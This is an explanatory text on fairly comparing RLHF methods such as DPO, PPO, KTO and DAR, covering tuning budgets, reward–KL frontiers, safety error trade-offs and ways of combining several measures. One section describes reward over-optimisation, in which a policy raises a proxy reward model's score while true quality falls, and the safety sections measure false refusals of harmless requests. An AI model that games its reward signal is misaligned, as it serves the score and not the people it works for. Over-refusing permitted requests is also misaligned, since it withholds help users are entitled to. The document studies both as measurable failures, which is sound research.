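A is the better choice for a developer with one or two tries, and B is better for one with three or more. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real models in an experiment with 50 random settings per method. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, had the higher expected score with up to about 10 tries, and a neural network had the higher score beyond that.

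The formula slightly underestimates the expected best on average, because it can draw the same run twice. A version that never repeats a run corrects this, but its estimates vary more. In the example, it puts B ahead after two tries, by 61.3 to 61.0, so five runs are too few to tell how many tries it takes for one method to overtake the other. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) recommends the formula that allows repeats, because its estimates were closer to the truth in simulations and less often favored the worse of two models.

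Both versions assume that developers choose settings at random, so they don't describe developers who adjust each run based on the last. Neither should be used to predict results for more tries than the researchers made. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands around the whole curve, which would show whether an apparent crossover could be due to chance.

### What should a fair comparison fix and disclose?

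| Item | What to keep the same | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the labelled preferences and any filtering | sources, sizes, and whether the method generates new responses or collects new labels |
| Starting model | the exact version, including its fine-tuning | how the researchers trained and selected it |
| Tuning budget | the number of tries or the total compute | every range and every result, including failed runs |
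| Selection rule | the measure and the validation data | how the rule chose both the settings and the stopping point |
| Compute | the type of processor, where possible | hours for the final run and for the whole search |
| Code | the evaluation program | the training program, with the details of each loss |

Researchers often can't give each method both the same number of settings to try and the same amount of compute. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, PPO took about three days, plus 10 hours to train the reward model, while DPO took 9 hours. If both used the same number of processors, a developer could try eight DPO settings in the time of one PPO run. Researchers can report both comparisons by plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried and again against processor-hours.

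Even when methods share a starting model, the choice of that model can change the gap between them. In Xu and colleagues' safety tests, extra fine-tuning of the starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by only 0.1, because PPO was already close to 100%. A study using only the model without this fine-tuning would therefore have reported a much larger gap than one using only the fine-tuned model. Repeating the comparison from a second starting model would show how much the gap depends on that choice.

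Researchers should choose settings on validation data and keep the test data for final scores. Ahrabian and colleagues used the test set to select their starting model. All three methods started from that model, so the choice didn't directly favour any of them, but it could make the absolute scores too high.

Papers often omit details of tuning, data and implementation. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference, and none reported everything that their paper, *Show Your Work*, recommends. Publishing the training code would answer many of the remaining questions, including what a program labelled DPO does when β is 0.

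## How can several measures be shown without hiding the trade-off?

Researchers often show two measures at once by plotting each policy as a point, with its KL divergence from the reference model on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. The best policies lie towards the top left. If a study trains each method with a single setting, the plot has only one point per method, and those points can be misleading.

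### From a point to a curve

The earlier example of two equally likely responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, shows why. The table gives the average reward and KL divergence of the best policy for each β.

| β | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 0.69 |

These points trace a curve, and no policy can lie above it. If one did, it would get more reward for the same KL divergence and so beat the optimal policy on its own objective. The slope of the curve at each point equals β, so as β falls, each further gain in reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 roughly doubles the KL divergence and adds only 0.12 to the reward.

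Suppose a study trains method A with β = 1 and method B with β = 0.1, and both find the best policy for their setting. B appears to earn far more reward and A to drift far less, even if their curves of reward against drift are identical. Giving both methods the same β doesn't solve this, because the same value restrains DPO and IPO to very different degrees. Running each method over its own range of settings and comparing the curves is better. One curve dominates another if, for every policy on the second, the first has a policy that is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

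Testing at only one sampling temperature can mislead in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best temperature. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the untrained model, so a test at one high temperature would have shown a much larger gap.

KL divergence must also be comparable across methods. Rafailov and colleagues sum it over the tokens of a response, so the same drift per token gives a larger total for longer responses. Averaging over tokens would remove that effect.

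### What the published curves found

The best-known plot of this kind comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels and served as the true reward, so they could measure that reward directly. Their 22 training runs covered PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12, DPO with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, simpler baselines, and versions of PPO that trained on the true reward. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's reward and KL divergence on test prompts.

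DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, and the researchers concluded that its trade-off "strictly dominates PPO". DPO even beat the versions of PPO trained on the true reward, so Shi and colleagues' later explanation, that PPO had a weak reward model, can't fully explain the result. Those PPO runs must have fallen short of the optimal curve for some other reason, such as their tuning or implementation. The claim also rests on only one small model and one task, and 22 runs across six methods allowed few repeats with different seeds.

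Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced P3O in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. The method samples two responses to a prompt and updates the policy using the difference between their rewards. They plot reward against KL divergence for checkpoints taken every 500 steps, so each curve shows the path of training. On Reddit summaries, DPO needed 25% more KL divergence than P3O to reach the same reward. On question answering, they report that P3O's frontier was "strictly dominant" over those of PPO and DPO. But P3O has two versions, which clip updates differently, and the question-answering plots compare one with PPO and the other with DPO, so they don't show that either version beats both.

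The same study conflicts with the DPO paper. Wu and colleagues found that DPO could reach a higher reward than PPO but drifted further for the reward it gained. They ran DPO online, on different tasks and with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. DPO's dominance in the sentiment experiment therefore doesn't hold in general.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared their method, KLQ, with PPO in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. KLQ learns to predict how much reward, minus the KL penalty, will follow each possible next token, and derives the policy from those predictions. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue with a range of KL penalties, then plotted the final policies' reward against their KL divergence. The two methods had very similar curves, and the team attributed most of the differences to noise.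 Reward sometimes fell as KL divergence rose, which can't happen on an optimal curve. The researchers lacked the computing power for many repeats, which would have shown how large the noise was.

The most recent of these methods is DAR (dual-regularised advantage regression), from He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They argue that a penalty for leaving the reference model can keep a policy away from the best responses if the reference model rarely produces them. DAR therefore penalises a weighted mixture of two distances:

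α · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + (1 − α) · KL( π ‖ πₜ )

Here π₀ is the reference model, πₜ is the policy at each stage of training, and α sets the balance. He et al. varied β for DAR and several rival methods, and report that DAR "consistently dominates the Pareto frontier" on all three datasets.

The results aren't directly comparable, because DAR's horizontal axis shows a weighted mixture of the distances from the reference model and the current policy, not the distance from the reference model alone. With α = 0.1, the value He and colleagues used in another experiment, a DAR policy 30 units from the reference model and 1 unit from the current policy would appear at 3.9. A rival equally far from the reference model would appear at 30. The lines are also quadratic curves fitted to the points, and the line marking DAR's best reward shows the peak of its fitted curve, which may be a reward that no trained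 model reached.

The win rates are better evidence for DAR. GPT-4 Turbo, which played no part in training, preferred DAR's summaries to the starting model's in 98.3% of comparisons, while it preferred GRPO's to the starting model's in 83.0%. On harmlessness the two methods were nearly level, at 85.8% for DAR and 85.5% for GRPO. So DAR may well write better summaries, but these results don't establish that it achieves more reward for the same drift.

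### Whose method wins?

In three of these four papers the researchers' own method did better than its rivals, and in the fourth it tied. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know their own method best and are likely to tune it most carefully. They also choose the rival's implementation, the definition of KL divergence and which version of their method to plot. A new method that loses to PPO is also less likely to be written up as a paper.

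All four used PPO for comparison, and Xu and colleagues showed how much PPO's results depend on its implementation. Brown and colleagues kept default settings that other developers had already optimised for PPO, so their comparison, if anything, favoured PPO. Their tie is therefore more informative than a narrow win over an untuned baseline would have been.

A paper's comparison between two rival methods is often more trustworthy than its headline result. Wu and colleagues had a reason to want P3O to win but much less reason to prefer PPO to DPO, though they may not have tuned either of those two thoroughly. The best evidence would come from a team that invented none of the methods and published every data point, including repeats and failed runs.

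Even a fair plot of reward against KL divergence has a narrow use. KL divergence isn't harmful in itself, since a policy has to move away from the reference model to improve. If one method's curve is the highest at every KL value, that method is better at increasing one reward with limited drift. The DPO experiment was meant to test this, but such a result doesn't show that users will prefer the method's responses.

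### When higher reward comes with worse responses

A reward model's score reflects true quality plus error, and training that raises the score can raise either. Suppose quality and error are independent and have the same distribution. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better in quality, and the other 2 points are error. Quality can even fall when the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

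Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, the gold score roughly followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

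gold score = d · (a − b · d)

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, then falls back to its starting level of zero when the divergence reaches 16. A plot of the smaller model's reward would show the policy at 16 as better than the policy at 4.

Later papers contain signs of the same problem. Wu and colleagues compared DPO with P3O on dialogue, using each method's highest-reward checkpoint. DPO had the higher average reward and a much higher KL divergence. It won 49.5% of the comparisons when judged by reward, but only 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. The difference is suggestive but small. If the comparison used 280 prompts, as their frontier plots for this dataset did, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 3 points.

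When He and colleagues lowered α in DAR, performance improved but the responses grew longer. At α = 0, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the responses became unnecessarily long and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response. While tuning PPO, Janiak and colleagues found that false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence exceeded 6, so they chose a penalty that kept it below that level.

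Two policies can also match on reward and KL but differ in quality. Brown and colleagues found similar reward–KL curves for KLQ and PPO, but GPT-4o mini rated KLQ's responses above PPO's at every KL penalty they tested. They used only 32 prompts per dataset, and the judge compared each pair of responses in both orders. The standard error of each win rate is therefore between 6 and 9 percentage points, depending on how often the two orders give the same verdict. The wins at different penalties are not independent evidence because they come from the same prompts.

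To detect over-optimisation, researchers can plot a second measure of quality, one that training didn't use, against the same KL axis. If the training reward keeps rising after the second measure has started to fall, the extra reward is not making the responses better. The second measure should have different weaknesses from the training reward, because another reward model trained on the same preferences may make the same errors.

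### A frontier of two safety errors

Frontiers are also useful for measures other than reward and KL divergence. Janiak and colleagues measured two kinds of safety error. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses on safety grounds, and the false acceptance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully. The table shows both rates for LLaMA-7B, as percentages, on 805 unfamiliar harmless prompts and 700 unfamiliar harmful ones.

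| Method | Refusals, temperature 0.1 | Acceptances, temperature 0.1 | Refusals, temperature 1.0 | Acceptances, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.2 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| PPO | 0.9 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| KTO | 0.8 | 31.2 | 0.9 | 28.6 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 39.0 | 1.7 | 41.6 |

Lower is better for both errors. At a temperature of 0.1, DPO, PPO and KTO are on the frontier. DPO accepts the fewest harmful requests, KTO refuses the fewest harmless ones, and PPO falls between them on both. PPO and KTO each dominate ORPO. At a temperature of 1.0, DPO dominates PPO, and only DPO and KTO remain on the frontier.

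KTO's place at the lower temperature depends on a gap of 0.1 percentage points, or about one prompt out of 805. The gap has a standard error of nearly 0.5 points if we treat the two results as independent. Rounding or a few missing judgements may also have affected the gap, because no whole number of refusals out of 805 rounds to 0.8%. The choice of judge matters even more. On responses from LLaMA-7B models, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the main judge about false refusals 45% to 48% of the time. Even a judge that agreed with the main judge 99% of the time would label about eight of the 805 responses differently.

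One solution is to decide in advance how small a difference to ignore. If differences below half a percentage point count as ties, PPO dominates KTO at a temperature of 0.1, because their refusal rates tie and PPO accepts far fewer harmful requests. The right threshold depends on the use. Half a point would mean 5,000 more refusals per million harmless requests, which some developers would not want to ignore.

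### How certain is the frontier?

Bootstrapping estimates each method's probability of being on the frontier. Researchers randomly draw 805 harmless and 700 harmful prompts from the original sets, with replacement. They recalculate both error rates for every method on these prompts and record which methods are on the frontier. After 1,000 repeats, a method's estimated probability is the share of repeats in which it was on the frontier. Janiak and colleagues could have calculated these shares from the resamples they drew for their confidence intervals.

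Calculating exactly how often each method is on the frontier requires the result for each prompt, but the published rates allow an approximation that treats all the results as independent. At a temperature of 0.1, DPO is on the frontier more than 99% of the time, PPO 98%, KTO 53% and ORPO 9%. The data therefore support placing DPO and PPO on the frontier but leave KTO's place uncertain.

These percentages depend on the published rates being correct, and PPO's false refusal rate of 0.9% at a temperature of 0.1 is doubtful. The three components of PPO's overall safety score are 81.4% for general harmlessness, 99.1% for answering harmless requests and 82.0% for handling harmful ones safely. They average 87.5%, but the published score is 85.7%, which would require a false refusal rate of about 6.3%. Averaging the components does reproduce the published scores of the other three methods. PPO's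 factuality and conciseness error rates at this temperature also conflict with its other scores, so the 0.9% may come from the wrong set of results. A rate of 6.3% would also be much closer to PPO's 5.2% at a temperature of 1.0.

The next table repeats the calculation with the higher rate.

| Method | On the frontier if PPO's refusal rate is 0.9% | If it is 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | above 99% | above 99% |
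| PPO | 98% | below 1% |
| KTO | 53% | 99% |
| ORPO | 9% | 18% |

The doubtful rate affects this comparison more than all the sampling error does. If the rate is 6.3%, DPO dominates PPO at both temperatures, and the apparent effect of temperature on the frontier disappears.

Bootstrapping can also miss some of the uncertainty. KTO refused none of the 533 harmless sequential instructions, so every resample of those prompts gives a refusal rate of zero. Yet a true rate of nearly 0.6% would produce no refusals in 533 prompts about 5% of the time. Resampling prompts also leaves out the variation between training runs. To include it, researchers need to train each method several times and resample both runs and prompts.

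### Tables, frontier plots and radar charts

A full table with a confidence interval for every score is the best record of a comparison. It is slow to read, but it lets readers compare any pair of measures, apply their own threshold for ties and check the totals. Readers can see that PPO's refusal rate is doubtful only because Janiak and colleagues published the components of the safety score.

A frontier plot shows a trade-off between two measures much faster, and error bars in both directions show which gaps are uncertain. With five measures there are ten possible pairs, and even all ten plots can give the wrong impression. Suppose four methods have these scores, with higher numbers better:

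| Method | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| X | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Plotting two measures at a time can hide a good method. Suppose method X beats method W on measures 1 and 2, Y beats it on 1 and 3, and Z beats it on 2 and 3. W is then dominated in every plot, even if no method beats it on all three measures and it is the only one without a serious weakness. Researchers should therefore use all the measures to work out the frontier, the set of methods that no other method dominates, and mark its members on each plot.

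Radar charts put all the measures in one picture. Each measure has its own axis running outwards from the centre, and lines join a method's scores into a polygon. Janiak and colleagues use them for their five qualities, and readers may naturally take the larger polygon to be the better method. For scores r₁ to r₅ on five equally spaced axes, the area is:

½ · sin 72° · ( r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁ )

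The order of the axes affects the area because the formula multiplies each score by its neighbours. On AlpacaEval and BeaverTails at a temperature of 1.0, PPO scores 0.56 for conciseness, 0.46 for proactivity, 0.86 for safety, 0.59 for factuality and 0.54 for diversity. DPO scores 0.26, 0.63, 0.92, 0.66 and 0.52 on the same measures. In that order, DPO's polygon has an area of 0.87 and PPO's has an area of 0.85. If the order is changed to safety, diversity, proactivity, factuality and conciseness, PPO's area is still 0.85 but DPO's falls to 0.78. DPO's area falls because its low conciseness score is now next to its high safety score, so the safety score adds less area.

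The area of a radar chart's polygon exaggerates an overall lead, since a method that is 10% better on every axis has a polygon 21% larger. The range of each axis also affects how large a difference looks. The six systems' overall diversity scores on AlpacaEval run only from 0.50 to 0.56, so they look tied on an axis from 0 to 1. If the axis ran from the lowest score to the highest, KTO would be at the centre and ORPO at the edge.

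In Janiak and colleagues' charts of the effect of temperature, the outermost labelled ring is 0.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 1.0 for PPO and DPO, so polygons of the same size can stand for different scores in different panels. The charts work for comparing two temperatures within one method, as intended, but they are a poor way to compare the methods.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. Researchers choose a reference point that is worse than every method on every measure. The hypervolume is the size of the region between that point and the frontier, which is an area with two measures and a volume with three. For any combination of scores in that region, at least one method does at least as well on every measure.

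At a temperature of 1.0, for example, the safety frontier consists of DPO and KTO. DPO has a false refusal rate of 2.2% and a false acceptance rate of 11.0%, and KTO has 0.9% and 28.6%. With a reference point of 6% false refusals and 60% false acceptances, DPO's rectangle is 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 wide and 60 − 11.0 = 49.0 high, so its area is 186. KTO's is 5.1 wide and 31.4 high, so its area is 160. The rectangles overlap, so KTO adds only a strip 1.3 wide and 31.4 high, with an area of 41. The hypervolume of the pair is therefore 186 + 41 = 227.

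Moving the reference point can change which method looks better on its own.

| Reference point (refusals, acceptances) | DPO alone | KTO alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, 60% | 186 | 160 | 227 |
| 3%, 60% | 39 | 66 | 80 |

Although neither method's results have changed, a reference point of 3% refusals puts DPO's 2.2% close to the worst value allowed, so DPO gets little credit for accepting far fewer harmful requests.

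Hypervolume avoids some problems of radar charts. The order of the measures makes no difference, and changing the units of a measure multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor. If one set of policies dominates another, it also has the larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume doesn't prove dominance, because two curves that cross can enclose areas of different sizes.

A method can also gain hypervolume through extra attempts, because adding a policy to a set can increase its hypervolume but never reduce it. Noise tends to raise hypervolume too, since a lucky score extends the frontier while an unlucky one is usually dominated by other points. Equal tuning budgets and separate validation data therefore matter for hypervolume too.

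For reward–KL curves, the reference point includes a maximum KL divergence, which researchers have to choose because KL divergence has no natural limit. A low maximum favours methods that gain reward quickly near the reference model, while a high one favours methods that keep improving as they move further from it. Researchers who report a hypervolume should therefore state the reference point and show whether the ranking changes under other reasonable choices.

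## When can several measures be combined into one score?

A developer who releases one model has to pick one point on the frontier. Many developers do this by combining the measures into one score, and the simplest such score is a weighted sum.

### Weighted sums

The two safety error rates from the previous section, at a temperature of 0.1, can be combined into a total penalty for each method, equal to its false refusal rate plus w times its false acceptance rate. Here w is how bad one percentage point of false acceptances is relative to one percentage point of false refusals.

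| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| DPO | 2.2 + 12.6w |
| PPO | 0.9 + 18.0w |
| KTO | 0.8 + 31.2w |
| ORPO | 1.2 + 39.0w |

PPO has a lower (better) combined score than KTO when 0.9 + 18.0w < 0.8 + 31.2w, which means w is above 0.1/13.2, or about 0.008. It has a lower score than DPO when 0.9 + 18.0w < 2.2 + 12.6w, which means w is below 1.3/5.4, or about 0.24. PPO is therefore best when w is between about 0.008 and 0.24, DPO is best above that range, and KTO is best below it. ORPO is never best because PPO and KTO each dominate it.

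Researchers should report these ranges instead of the winner at one weight, so that readers can apply their own weights. The limits also need error bars. The lower limit depends on a difference of about one prompt between PPO and KTO. If we treat the methods' results as independent, sampling error alone could put the upper limit anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.9. If PPO's doubtful refusal rate is really 6.3%, PPO never wins, and DPO replaces KTO as the winner at a weight of about 0.075.

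The weight w applies to error rates, so it equals the relative severity of two individual errors only if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. On a service where 1% of requests are harmful, PPO has the best score if one false acceptance is between 0.75 and 24 times as bad as one false refusal. A developer who considers a false acceptance 10 times as bad should choose PPO for that service but DPO for one where half the requests are harmful.

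### How rescaling changes the weights

Measures come in different units, so researchers often rescale each one to run from 0 for the best method to 1 for the worst, then add them with equal weights. Rescaling divides each measure by its range, which itself weights the measures, so the combined score is less neutral than it looks.

At a temperature of 1.0, the four methods' false refusal rates span 4.3 points and their false acceptance rates span 30.6. Rescaling each rate by its range gives false acceptances a weight w of 4.3/30.6, or 0.14, relative to false refusals. DPO then wins with a combined score of 0.30 to KTO's 0.58, where lower is better. Removing PPO, which has the highest false refusal rate and which DPO dominates at this temperature, shrinks the range of false refusals to 1.3 points and lowers w to 0.04. KTO now wins with 0.58 to DPO's 1.00, so the order of the other methods can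 depend on whether a dominated method is included.

Fixing the ends of each scale before seeing the results prevents this. Leaving scores in their original units also prevents it, although those units imply weights too. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average, and that averages reward progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones.

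They also measured how far rankings can move on seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks. They calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers. This shrinks every gap between models on a task by the same proportion, which has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight.

One study of OpenLLM, a leaderboard of open models, considered cases where each of the six tasks kept at least half its labels, so that no task had more than twice the weight of another. In the worst case found, 13% of the pairs of models changed order and one model moved 45% of the way through a ranking of 100. Few people could justify a set of weights precisely enough to rule out doubling one of them.

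### Frontier methods that no weight selects

A weighted sum can also miss methods on the frontier. Suppose PPO's false refusal rate at a temperature of 0.1 were 2.0%. PPO would still be on the frontier, but it would not rank first at any weight, because it would beat DPO only if w were below 0.037 and KTO only if w were above 0.091.

On a plot of the two error rates, this version of PPO lies above the straight line between DPO and KTO. A developer could match PPO's false acceptance rate of 18.0% and refuse fewer harmless requests (1.8%) by randomly sending 71% of requests to the DPO model and the rest to the KTO model. It is therefore reasonable to reject PPO if the developer is willing to run two models. If the developer can release only one, PPO might be the best compromise, but a weighted sum would rule it out.

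### Average rank

Average rank uses only the order of the methods on each measure, so it avoids the problem of units. But it has a version of the problem PPO caused above. Suppose A beats B on three measures and B beats A on two, and then someone adds method C.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Order on measures 1 to 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on measures 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| A's average rank | 1.4 | 1.8 |
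| B's average rank | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A leads until C is added to the comparison. B then leads, even though C does worse than B on every measure, because adding C moves A down one place on measures 4 and 5, while C never ranks between A and B on the others.

The same thing happens with real alignment methods. The next table ranks Janiak and colleagues' LLaMA-7B models on the study's five qualities, using scores on AlpacaEval and BeaverTails at a temperature of 1.0.

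| Methods in the comparison | DPO's average rank | PPO's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and PPO | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| With KTO and ORPO | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| With supervised fine-tuning as well | 2.6 | 2.4 |

DPO first leads PPO, then ties, then loses, although neither model's scores change. The ranks also don't reflect the size of each gap, so PPO's lead in diversity, 0.54 to 0.52, counts as much as DPO's 17-point lead in proactivity.

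*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in HELM, a set of tests that records several measures for each language model. The paper ranks 15 models on high school world history by accuracy, running time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth, but adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

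HELM usually ranks models by mean win rate, which gives the same order as average rank. Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks that rank models this way, looking for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the ranking of the top fifth. In over half the benchmarks, adding weaker models could move at least one top model by at least half the length of that ranking.

This effect is less serious than it sounds. Seven of the eleven benchmarks covered only 26 models, so the top fifth contained about five, and half the length of that shorter ranking is two places. The search also targeted the most disruptive additions, and ordinary additions would usually change the ranking less.

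More importantly for alignment, they found that rankings were less stable when tasks disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and the share of pairs that could change order was 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for win rates. Researchers who study alignment methods often choose measures because they expect them to conflict, so their combined rankings are likely to be among the less stable.

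### Majority votes and cycles

Another rule compares two methods at a time and puts A above B if A is better on more measures. Adding C can't change the result for A and B. But three methods can form a cycle, as GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 do on HELM's formal logic questions:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
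| Answer length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model ranks first, another beats it on two of the three measures.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they got that figure by searching for cycles. They also tested 83 sets of three to five models with many combinations of measures. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Many of those combinations contained several nearly identical versions of accuracy, which rarely rank models differently. With one accuracy measure, running time and answer length, majority voting was consistent in 81% of cases. That result is probably the better guide for alignment methods, because their measures often conflict.

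Janiak and colleagues' scores produce no cycle. DPO beats each of PPO, KTO, ORPO and supervised fine-tuning on three of the five measures. But this result depends on which measures the researchers included. Proactivity ranks the methods almost exactly as safety does, so including both nearly counts safety twice. Without proactivity, DPO and PPO tie at two measures each. Choosing which measures to include therefore sets weights, even if the paper doesn't state any.

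### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some fault of this kind is unavoidable for rules that use only rankings. Suppose at least two measures each rank at least three methods, with ties allowed. No rule for producing an overall ranking can meet all these conditions:

- **Universal domain and ordering.** For every possible combination of rankings, the rule gives a complete overall ranking with no cycles.
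- **Weak Pareto.** If A ranks above B on every measure, A ranks above B overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single measure whose strict preferences always decide the overall order, whatever the other measures show.

Average rank breaks independence, and majority voting sometimes gives a cycle instead of a ranking. Using accuracy alone avoids both faults but breaks Arrow's non-dictatorship condition. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) criticised averaging scores and proposed eight voting procedures instead. These may suit particular purposes better, but any rule that uses only rankings will still break one of Arrow's conditions on some table.

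Not every table has this problem. If one method is strictly better than all the others on every measure, any rule that meets the Pareto condition puts it first. With only two methods, a majority vote meets all the theorem's conditions.

Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is an unreasonable demand for benchmarks, because real measures are related. They describe several patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. In one, the methods can be arranged along a line, perhaps from cautious to permissive, so that each measure's ranking peaks at one position and falls with distance from it in either direction. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then never produces a cycle.

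Janiak and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. On such a line, the lowest-ranked method is always at one end, so at most two methods can ever come last. But DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO each come last on at least one measure. Majority voting still ranks them consistently, so the pattern is sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores, because the sum uses the size of the gaps between scores, which rankings leave out. If the scales and weights are fixed in advance, the order of methods A and B depends only on their own scores, and adding method C can't change it. But someone has to decide how many points on one measure are worth a point on another.

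### Minimum standards and one target

Some developers avoid that decision by setting a minimum standard on every measure but one and choosing the method that does best on the remaining one. In the safety example at a temperature of 0.1, a developer could set a maximum false acceptance rate and pick the method with the fewest false refusals.

| Maximum false acceptance rate | Choice |
|---|---|
| below 12.6% | none |
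| 12.6% to just under 18.0% | DPO |
| 18.0% to just under 31.2% | PPO |
| 31.2% or more | KTO |

This rule can select frontier methods that a weighted sum misses. With a limit of 20%, it would still select PPO even if PPO refused 2.0% of harmless requests. It also suits requirements that are actual limits, such as a legal duty or a promise that a new model will be at least as safe as the current one.

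Without such a reason, the limit is as arbitrary as a weight. A limit also treats a tiny miss as a failure and gives no credit for doing much better than required. Sampling error makes pass-or-fail results less reliable near the limit. PPO's 18.0% comes from 700 prompts, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. A developer who wanted the whole 95% confidence interval to be below 20% would choose DPO instead. Researchers can report how the choice changes with the limit, as the table does, just as they can report ranges of weights.

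A related rule compares methods on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) applies it to agents, which take several steps to complete a task. In the paper's example, agent A completes all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and agent B completes four in an average of 7.75. A scores better on both measures, but B is one step faster on every task that both complete. A's average is lower only because it includes the fifth task, which A finished in one step and B failed.

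Diaz therefore compares the agents on each task, first by success and then by speed, and B wins four of the five. This corrects the misleading averages, but it counts saving one step as much as completing a task that the other agent failed. A user who needs every task done should still choose A. Combining measures task by task still requires deciding how much each one matters.

Gordienko and colleagues combine majority voting with a target measure, the one that matters most for the application. If voting gives no complete ranking, they look for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and use the target measure to choose from that group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Voting gave a complete ranking on 40 datasets, a single winner on another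 21, and a shorter list of models on 18 of the remaining 19.

They also resampled the questions in HELM to check how much the result depended on them. Where the original majority ranking had no cycle, the winner still beat every other model in 87% of resamples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. A recommendation for one method is therefore likely to be more stable than a full ranking.

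### Who should set the weights?

Researchers can infer the weights from people's judgements. Raters score each response for qualities such as accuracy and clarity and also give it an overall score, and researchers estimate how the overall score depends on the others. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show why a weighted sum can be a poor estimate of this relationship. They cite a study of views on who should receive donated kidneys, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum.

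Unbalanced data make this problem worse. Suppose raters reject every unsafe response, but almost all the responses they see are safe. Differences in clarity will then explain most of the variation in overall scores, and safety may appear to matter little. Kitch and Shah prove that with unbalanced data, a weighted sum can even make the less important of two criteria appear more important.

Their own method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It keeps the estimate close to a weighted sum unless the data support a more complicated pattern. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, it reduced one estimate of the avoidable error by up to 69% compared with linear regression. But the ratings were so noisy that the method predicted individual scores only modestly better.

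Kitch and Shah also applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and give an overall score. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score. They then estimated what would happen if every reviewer combined the three ratings in the way reviewers did collectively. Under a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, nearly 16% of decisions would change.

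Some of that difference may come from problems that a reviewer noticed but none of the three ratings covers, rather than from bias. It still suggests that people who agree about a paper's qualities can disagree about whether to accept it. The same could easily happen with model responses, and one set of learned weights would hide the disagreement. Researchers could estimate weights separately for different groups of raters and check whether the same method wins for each group.

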